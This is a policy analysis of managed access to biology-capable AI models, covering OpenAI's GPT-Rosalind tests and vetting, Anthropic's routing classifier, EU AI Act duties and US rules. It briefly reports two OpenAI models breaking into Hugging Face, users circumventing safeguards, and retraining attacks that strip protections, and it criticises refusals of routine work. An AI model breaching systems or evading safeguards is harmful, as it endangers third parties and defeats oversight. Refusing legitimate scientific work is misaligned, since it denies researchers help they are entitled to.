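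Some of the usefulness and risk tests are very similar. Labwork Bench, a usefulness test, tests models on how changes to a real laboratory procedure affect the result, for purposes that include troubleshooting. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 55.8%. TroubleshootingBench, a risk test, requires models to find and fix errors in 52 procedures that scientists with doctorates had used. A scientist would welcome a gain on either test, but OpenAI treats only TroubleshootingBench as evidence about hazard, apparently because it built the test for that purpose.

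OpenAI and Anthropic also seem to have used the same test for different purposes. When it launched GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI reported results on a task from the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, in which models predict and design RNA sequences and evaluators compare them with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The model's best of ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of the experts on prediction and at about the 84th on design. Using the best of ten may overstate its performance relative to the experts, depending on how many attempts they had. OpenAI presented the results as a sign that the model would be useful in industry. Anthropic included what looks like the same test, also with 57 people, in its evidence on whether Mythos 5.1 could replace scarce weapons experts.

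OpenAI set thresholds for two of the risk tests. In one, the model must identify which of five very similar proteins attaches to its target. OpenAI proposes 50% correct as the threshold for concern because biological projects take many steps and one unreliable step can make a project fail. That reasoning seems to support a higher threshold, because four independent steps that each work half the time all succeed only about 6% of the time, compared with about 66% if each works 90% of the time. A 50% threshold is therefore cautious, which is probably right for a warning sign. The other test compares the model's DNA designs with those of a simple, freely available program. OpenAI set the threshold at winning 80% of the comparisons, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 fell well short.

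GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or outperformed GPT-5.5 on every biological risk test except one on virology. OpenAI placed both models in its High category, below Critical. Only one of them has a real-time filter. OpenAI allowed looser safeguards on the other because it had vetted that model's users, not because of the test scores.

OpenAI's restricted model did worse than GPT-5.5 Pro on tests about virology and making biological threats. OpenAI did not train it specifically on these subjects, and GPT-5.5 Pro uses roughly ten times as much computing to answer. Approved biologists get a model that is modestly better at laboratory tasks and, probably more important to them, less likely to refuse their requests.

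The system card gives no figure for that second gain. None of its evaluations measures refusals, so outsiders can't check how much routine work GPT-Rosalind-5.5 now accepts, or whether it still declines the malicious requests that OpenAI trained it to refuse. Existing refusal benchmarks could test both.

### Free access for biodefence and universities

OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense in May 2026 for people building defences against outbreaks. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* states that academic groups, nonprofits, government-affiliated teams and companies with a public mission can apply from any country. OpenAI pays for access and helps launch the finished tool. The application page, OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, offers free use through the API and invites existing and new applications. Applicants must explain how their work would make society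 more resilient.

At the same time, OpenAI opened an access route for US government bodies and allied partners with approved public-health or biodefence missions. Its partners include CEPI and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which is studying how AI can help design medical countermeasures.

The hazard varies a lot across this work. Forecasting how an outbreak will spread, or studying measures such as ventilation, needs little of the knowledge that worries biosecurity specialists. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's plan to use GPT-Rosalind in a protein-engineering system, partly to characterise emerging biological threats, comes much closer to needing that knowledge. "Biodefence" describes an applicant's purpose, and two applicants with equally good purposes may need very different abilities from the model. OpenAI says it considers the proposed use and scope of access when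 reviewing applications, so it could treat such applicants differently. The announcement describes no monitoring specific to the programme, and presumably the general GPT-Rosalind rules apply.

The general rule against products for outsiders suits a warning system poorly, because the system is of little use if only its developer may run it. A sponsored developer would presumably need separate terms.

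OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced a separate access plan for university laboratories on 15 October. According to Sina Finance's *OpenAI：Rosalind 学术计划提供最多 30 个* (2026), the Rosalind Academic Plan gives a laboratory up to 30 free seats for 12 months but no API access, so the laboratory can't connect the model to its own software the way an approved company can. The head of the laboratory or a designated lead applies, and the plan has its own eligibility and verification rules. Approval covers only that laboratory, so others at the same university have to apply separately.

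This removes some of the cost that NTI's interviewees worried about, but only for laboratories at US universities. A university group in Nairobi could apply for biodefence sponsorship if its project fits, or for ordinary access under a paid contract. Scientists with no institution have an even harder time, because OpenAI describes application routes only for organisations and laboratories. Feldman and colleagues would accept that result for the most dangerous tools, but GPT-Rosalind also reads papers and analyses data, so the rule denies independent researchers much harmless help. They can still use the free plug-in that OpenAI released at launch, which connects its general models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools.

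### How Anthropic's approach differs

OpenAI trained a separate series of models for approved biologists, whereas Anthropic gives them its public model with fewer safeguards.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Less restricted model | GPT-Rosalind, with extra life-science training | Claude Mythos, the same model as the public Claude Fable with some safeguards lifted |
| Who can apply | Organisations in any eligible country; laboratories at US universities | Life scientists and organisations, subject to vetting |
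| What everyone else gets | General models with real-time blocking of unsafe answers | Claude Fable, with a classifier that sends flagged biology requests to a weaker model |

The difference affects what a biologist loses by failing the check. With Anthropic, an unverified virologist can use the company's strongest public model for programming or writing but only a weaker one for virology. With OpenAI, the same person gets neither the extra biology training nor the looser safeguards. Anthropic's arrangement is also easier to study, because any difference between Fable and Mythos on the same routine tasks would come almost entirely from the safeguards. A comparison of GPT-5.5 with GPT-Rosalind-5.5 would reflect both the safeguards and the training.

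Both companies also run large programmes that make their models cheaper for scientists in general. Anthropic is offering 10,000 scientists free or discounted Claude subscriptions for a year (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). A discounted subscription does not by itself give access to a less restricted model, and a biologist may need both.

### Misuse by scientists

Managed access assumes that a qualified scientist at a real institution is a safer user than an anonymous user. That is very likely true on average, but there are exceptions. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026 describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons.

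A great deal of legitimate research on dangerous pathogens could also support a weapon, so five cases of such work do not establish five attempts to build one. Calculating a rate of misuse would require the number of scientists who used Claude for similar work.

Still, the cases are evidence against treating scientific training as proof of good intent. A degree and publications show that someone could use the answers, which is a reason for more care when the request is dangerous. OpenAI's checks on the proposed use, and on whether later activity matches it, address this problem better than its checks on whether the organisation is real. They would work only if the stated purpose were specific enough to exclude some requests, since "vaccine research" would cover almost anything a virologist might ask.

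### Numbers that would show whether the programmes work

There is stronger evidence that filters burden honest biologists than that credentialing relieves the burden. Refusal benchmarks have measured how often general models decline routine tasks. Individual complaints, such as The Next Web's account of Fable 5 sessions that stopped during harmless work, are anecdotes from people annoyed enough to speak up. Neither shows what happens after a biologist applies for credentialed access.

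OpenAI's system card and customer guide describe the checks but don't state how many organisations have applied, how many OpenAI has turned away or how long a decision takes. They also don't give the number of investigations or withdrawn accounts among approved customers. *Request access*, an application form from the preview stage, stated only that organisations OpenAI couldn't admit yet might be eligible later.

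None of these figures would be hazardous to publish, and OpenAI has released similar ones for a different programme. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) announced free access to OpenAI's general models for 100,000 researchers on 29 July. By 10 August, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications, covering up to 65,000 people, and had started a waiting list. It planned to fill the first 10,000 places by lottery among eligible applicants.

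A lottery is a fair way to share out free seats, but someone has to read the applications for a less restricted biology model and decide who should have it. If even a tenth of the 13,000 had needed that kind of review, OpenAI would have had to judge 1,300 cases in under two weeks. Reviewing whole organisations keeps the number down, which may be one reason OpenAI does this, though it leaves more of the judgement about individuals to employers.

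The figures would need careful interpretation. A low refusal rate could mean that reviewers are lenient or that doubtful applicants don't apply. An absence of reported misuse among approved users could mean that the vetting works or that the monitoring misses misuse. Anthropic's eleven-month classifier failure shows that a company can be wrong about its own monitoring. Refusals broken down by country and type of institution would be more useful than a single total, because they could show whether the checks favour well-known institutions, as Carter and Butchello feared.

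Appeals are the least developed part of OpenAI's process. OpenAI tells applicants with questions about a decision to follow the instructions in the notice, and to contact customer support if the next step is unclear. It warns that reapplying doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI's guide doesn't mention an independent reviewer or a deadline, both of which Bloomfield and colleagues included in their plan for pathogen data.

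## Thresholds, laws and institutional review

OpenAI and Anthropic run their access programmes under their own policies, which they can change, as Anthropic did with its threshold for new weapons. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that AI biosecurity needs clear triggers for action before a crisis. EU law already has something like a trigger for the most advanced general-purpose models, although each company decides much of what activates it. The US government has binding rules for the laboratory research it funds, but its main proposals for regulating frontier AI are still bills.

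### If-then rules

On 8 December 2026 RAND published an if-then framework for specialised biological tools, the approach that the National Academies had recommended in 2025. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee et al., 2026) identifies hazardous capabilities and their risk thresholds, then matches the capabilities to policy responses, including preparations that policymakers can make before the capabilities advance. The framework is meant to fill a gap in current governance, which has no mechanism for tying safeguards to specific advances and can't respond in near real time.

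Any if-then rule, such as one for tools that predict immune escape, needs a threshold that a tester can check, such as a set level of performance on an agreed test. Crossing it might trigger a full risk assessment, followed by managed access if the assessment confirmed the hazard. Somebody also needs the authority to run the test, declare that a tool has crossed the threshold and make its developer comply. For a university group, that could be the agency funding the work. For a company that pays for its own research, it would probably have to be a regulator.

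Lee and colleagues offer their framework as non-binding advice to public and private decision-makers. The National Academies directed their earlier if-then recommendation to the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both could watch for new datasets and abilities, but neither regulates the software that universities publish.

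RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes workshops whose specialist participants strongly supported "modular" if-then thresholds tied to predefined responses. They also wanted specific, measurable indicators of risk instead of broad hypothetical scenarios. Their support is a reason to try such a system, but it can't show how often the thresholds would trigger too late or without good reason.

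In Owens (2026), *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, Steph Guerra of RAND says that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". If that is correct, there may still be time to agree on responses before they are. But outsiders can't easily check the claim until specialists agree on what the thresholds are.

### What the EU requires of general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly those at or near the frontier that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must assess and mitigate the risks, including biological ones.

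These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs the Code agrees to go through these steps before it releases a model:

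1. Identify the risks and write scenarios for how harm could happen. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies must always include chemical and biological threats.
2. Test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. Compare the results with "risk tiers" that the company has defined, leaving a safety margin for weak testing or safeguards that fail.
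4. Release the model only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise the company must add safeguards or restrict access, then assess the risk again.
5. Send a report to the Commission's AI Office that justifies the decision and states the conditions under which the justification would stop holding.

The Code treats a capability benchmark as evidence for a risk assessment, not as a substitute for one. It lists benchmarks as one evaluation method alongside red-teaming and uplift studies, and it requires a separate estimate of probability and severity. However, that estimate can be as simple as the word "moderate", while the tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do. A company could therefore follow the Code and still base its assessment mostly on test scores.

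The company also defines the tiers. It must include at least one that the model hasn't reached and forecast when the model will reach it. But Anthropic and OpenAI could presumably keep their different thresholds for help with new weapons, so the same test result could require stronger safeguards at one company and not at the other.

Companies do not have to sign the Code of Practice. According to the Code's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs.

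Enforcement will depend heavily on staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when the new powers began, although Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described Brussels as the world's top AI regulator. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit.

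The Office also relies on companies to tell it what has gone wrong. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. That case involved computer security, but an undisclosed failure of a biology filter would pose the same problem.

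#### GovAI's five priorities

In October 2026 GovAI made nine recommendations for assessing biological risk under the Act, on the grounds that companies still have wide discretion over how they evaluate and report it. It gives priority to five:

- evaluate the biological risks of trusted access deployments;
- set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting for use after release;
- report how well safeguards perform and withstand attempts at misuse;
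- map capability thresholds to named responses;
- report uplift in a standard format.

The recommendation on trusted access fills a gap in evaluations, which have mostly covered the standard product. An approved biologist may get a model with fewer filters, so the company's vetting and monitoring become part of the safeguards. OpenAI published hazard tests for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, but those tests can't show whether the vetting works.

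The Code would be close to an if-then framework if it mapped thresholds to responses. It now requires a company to give only a "high-level description" of the safeguards it would need at each tier. The AI Office could check a named response more easily, provided someone can tell whether the safeguard works. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, or to decide how much stronger they should become as models improve.

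Some of the October recommendations depend on the AI Office issuing new guidance or revising the Code. The drafters suggested reviewing the Code about every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027. Meanwhile, the Office is paying for better tests. In February, SecureBio (2026) announced that the Office had chosen a consortium that includes SecureBio and GovAI to help it monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. GovAI therefore has inside knowledge of the problem, but it is also recommending more of the kind of work it does under contract.

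### Why specialised tools mostly escape the EU rules

Under the EU AI Act, a model can have systemic risk only if it counts as general-purpose. According to the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 is a protein model that generates amino-acid sequences. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that "language" in the guidelines means human language and that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3.

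The exclusion fits badly with the Act. Its criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk mention biological sequences as a type of input or output, which suggests that legislators had biological models in mind. One of its recitals also says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data using self-supervision, should count as general. The open version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters, but the guidelines list models of "physical systems" among their examples of models that are not general-purpose.

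*Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) suggests two ways to close the gap without changing the Act. The AI Office could state that protein and DNA sequences count as language, or it could use an exception for models that show "significant generality" despite failing the usual test. Qureshi and colleagues think the quickest remedy is for the Commission to designate ESM3 directly, preferably while revising the guidelines. Hopkins prefers general guidance because case-by-case decisions could be inconsistent and would miss any model that nobody brought to the Office's attention.

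Counting sequences as language might have less effect than it appears to. Qureshi and colleagues say that the smallest version of ESM3, the one anyone can download, took about 10²⁴ operations to train. That figure is far too high for a model of its size. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter for each unit of training data, gives roughly 6.5 × 10²¹ from the figures they cite. Hopkins gives 10²⁴ for the largest version, which is much more plausible. If that is right, the open version would still not meet the computing criterion, and the new reading would mainly cover the larger versions, which EvolutionaryScale already keeps on its own servers with filters.

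The rules were also designed for a few large companies. The Code's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, while hundreds of university groups publish biological tools. Models developed solely for scientific research are exempt. A specialised tool may still be considered indirectly, because under the Code, providers of general-purpose models should take into account other software that people could foreseeably connect to their models.

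### Research rules, CAISI and the bills before Congress

The US government changed its rules on dual-use research in 2026. A 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May 2025, the White House ordered its science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The replacement came out almost 15 months later.

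The new policy ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous, and for certain research abroad. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) adds that the policy introduces stricter review and reporting, including independent assessments of some projects. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the policy bases oversight on the possible consequences of the research instead of a limited list of pathogens. Pannu and colleagues made a similar choice for AI by listing abilities instead of organisms.

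The funding ban is in effect a binding if-then rule, since research that meets the definition loses its federal money, but it applies to experiments. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy also covers AI, but monitoring a danger is much weaker than requiring a developer to test or restrict a model. A policy that works through grants also has much less influence over a company that pays for its own research.

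CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, is the main federal body for testing AI models and has commissioned biological evaluations from SecureBio. These tests can inform officials and developers, but the results don't trigger any required response. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that developers often define the scope of outside testing themselves and that nothing ensures they act on the findings.

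The government can nevertheless stop a model quickly, as its June directive on Claude Fable 5 showed. Officials, concerned mainly about cyberattacks, feared that users could get around the model's safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it. The Department has since lifted the restriction but keeps the right to reimpose it. SecureBio worries that officials would improvise in the same way over a biological model, where dangerous abilities are much harder to detect.

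Bills and other legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI fill a 15-page appendix in *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three major proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. None of the three is law, but all would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

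| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for some harms; most measures would take 18 months to start |

The MONITOR Act would link testing to release most directly, because a company would need permission before launching. Whether any of the three would apply to specialised biological tools depends on how its final text defines covered models. A definition based on computing power alone would probably exclude most of these tools.

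SecureBio proposes a less demanding start, in which the government would require independent biological evaluations of any model it buys or deploys and offer some liability protection to developers that submit to testing and fix the problems found. It also wants standard tests, so that scores can be compared across models, and a national access standard that keeps advanced biological abilities from unverified users by default. Virginia has begun to study a related idea, in which expert bodies would check voluntarily submitted models and certify those that pass.

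Government purchasing is a practical way to influence developers because it doesn't need a new licensing system, but it wouldn't affect those that have no interest in selling to the government. SecureBio sells evaluations, so it would benefit from a rule requiring them. An if-then rule is supposed to settle who declares that a model has crossed a threshold and what should happen next, but SecureBio acknowledges that its plan leaves both open.

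### Can a research committee review a general model?

Universities already have a process for judging dual-use work before it begins. *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks when using artificial intelligence* (Hattab, 2026) adapts a three-phase version of it to AI in the life sciences. The phases are identification, risk–benefit analysis, and iterative review and decision.

For a project on immune escape, identification would mean recognizing that the work could help someone evade a vaccine, even if the researchers only want to improve one. The committee would then compare the expected benefit with the possible harm. The two usually have no common scale, so reviewers tend to ask whether a safer method could answer the same question and whether conditions on the work would reduce the risk enough. In the last phase, they approve, change or reject the project, and they review it again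 if the results are more hazardous than expected.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) removes some of this discretion. It states that in clear cases the potential benefits don't outweigh the risks and nobody anywhere should do the research. A fixed prohibition is easier to enforce and doesn't depend on how cautious a particular committee is, but it also rules out any unusually valuable project that meets the definition of prohibited research.

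Project review suits specialised tools fairly well. As Hanke and colleagues observed, developers of these tools often know what ability they are aiming for before training, so a committee can consider the training data and the release plan while both are still easy to change. Hattab's approach also covers scientists who use somebody else's model, where the committee can again assess a defined purpose and a named team.

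The committee has much less information when it reviews a general language model, because the developer can't list the projects that millions of users will bring to it. The benefits range from homework help to drug discovery, so if reviewers simply added them up, almost any risk would look small in comparison. A university committee also has no authority over users elsewhere, and many committees would lack members who can evaluate a safeguard classifier.

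A regulator or an independent body could assess the general model and its safeguards, while local committees review particular projects that need less restricted access. This would resemble the first tier of *Know Your Scientist*, where an institution vouches for the proposed use. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* suggests also requiring a biosafety certification or similar assurance for access to high-risk models. It covers accidents as well as attacks, because AI may lead under-resourced laboratories and hobbyists to attempt work they can't do safely. Certification would be more relevant evidence than a university email address, but it would also be another obstacle for the scientists whom institutional checks already tend to exclude.

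### Objections to binding thresholds

Critics of fixed thresholds can cite the AI Act's 10²⁵ figure, which covered only a handful of models when legislators chose it. The Code's drafters warned that hundreds might exceed it within a few years, yet it still wouldn't cover any of the specialised tools for which Epoch AI found a computing figure. Thresholds based on tested abilities should stay useful for longer, and the Code requires companies to review their frameworks at least once a year. A badly set threshold also does less harm if it triggers a closer assessment, as the National Academies proposed, than if it triggers a ban.

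Peppin and colleagues call for sound threat models and rigorous tests. This demand is harder to answer, because a law that requires a weak test could produce paperwork and false confidence. The best reply is to make the legal consequences depend on the strength of the evidence. A doubtful benchmark result can justify requiring a company to investigate further, but a lasting restriction should require stronger evidence, such as an uplift trial or a detailed expert assessment.

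Another objection is that regulation would stifle academic research. Hopkins replies that the AI Act's strictest duties would apply only to the most powerful models and that the research exemption protects academic work. But universities build most specialised tools and often release them openly, so a broad exemption could protect some of the tools that most need review. It would be better to base exemptions on how hazardous a tool is, regardless of who built it, and to help small groups with the cost. Guerra told Owens that data restrictions are compatible with ambitious science. She wants large projects to produce the data needed to cure diseases, with tiered access that reserves the datasets most relevant to misuse for legitimate scientists.

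Open-weight models are the hardest case. Under the Code, a company's duty to protect a model from theft ends once anyone can download the parameters, and it doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download. This exemption is sensible because guarding a weaker model would achieve little, but it means each strong open release can reduce the protection required for other models. If the Commission ordered a model's withdrawal, the order would also not remove copies that people already have.

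Developers of open-weight models with systemic risk must still make their safeguards robust. The Code mentions attacks that retrain a model to remove its protections, and requires safeguards to suit the way the developer plans to release the model. A developer that can't meet that standard would have to keep the parameters private, at least at first. Governments have to rely on other barriers for models that are already public or come from developers who ignore the rules. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cover DNA synthesis screening and laboratory regulation alongside the governance of models, and the RAND strategy that Owens describes includes disrupting access to the materials needed for a weapon.
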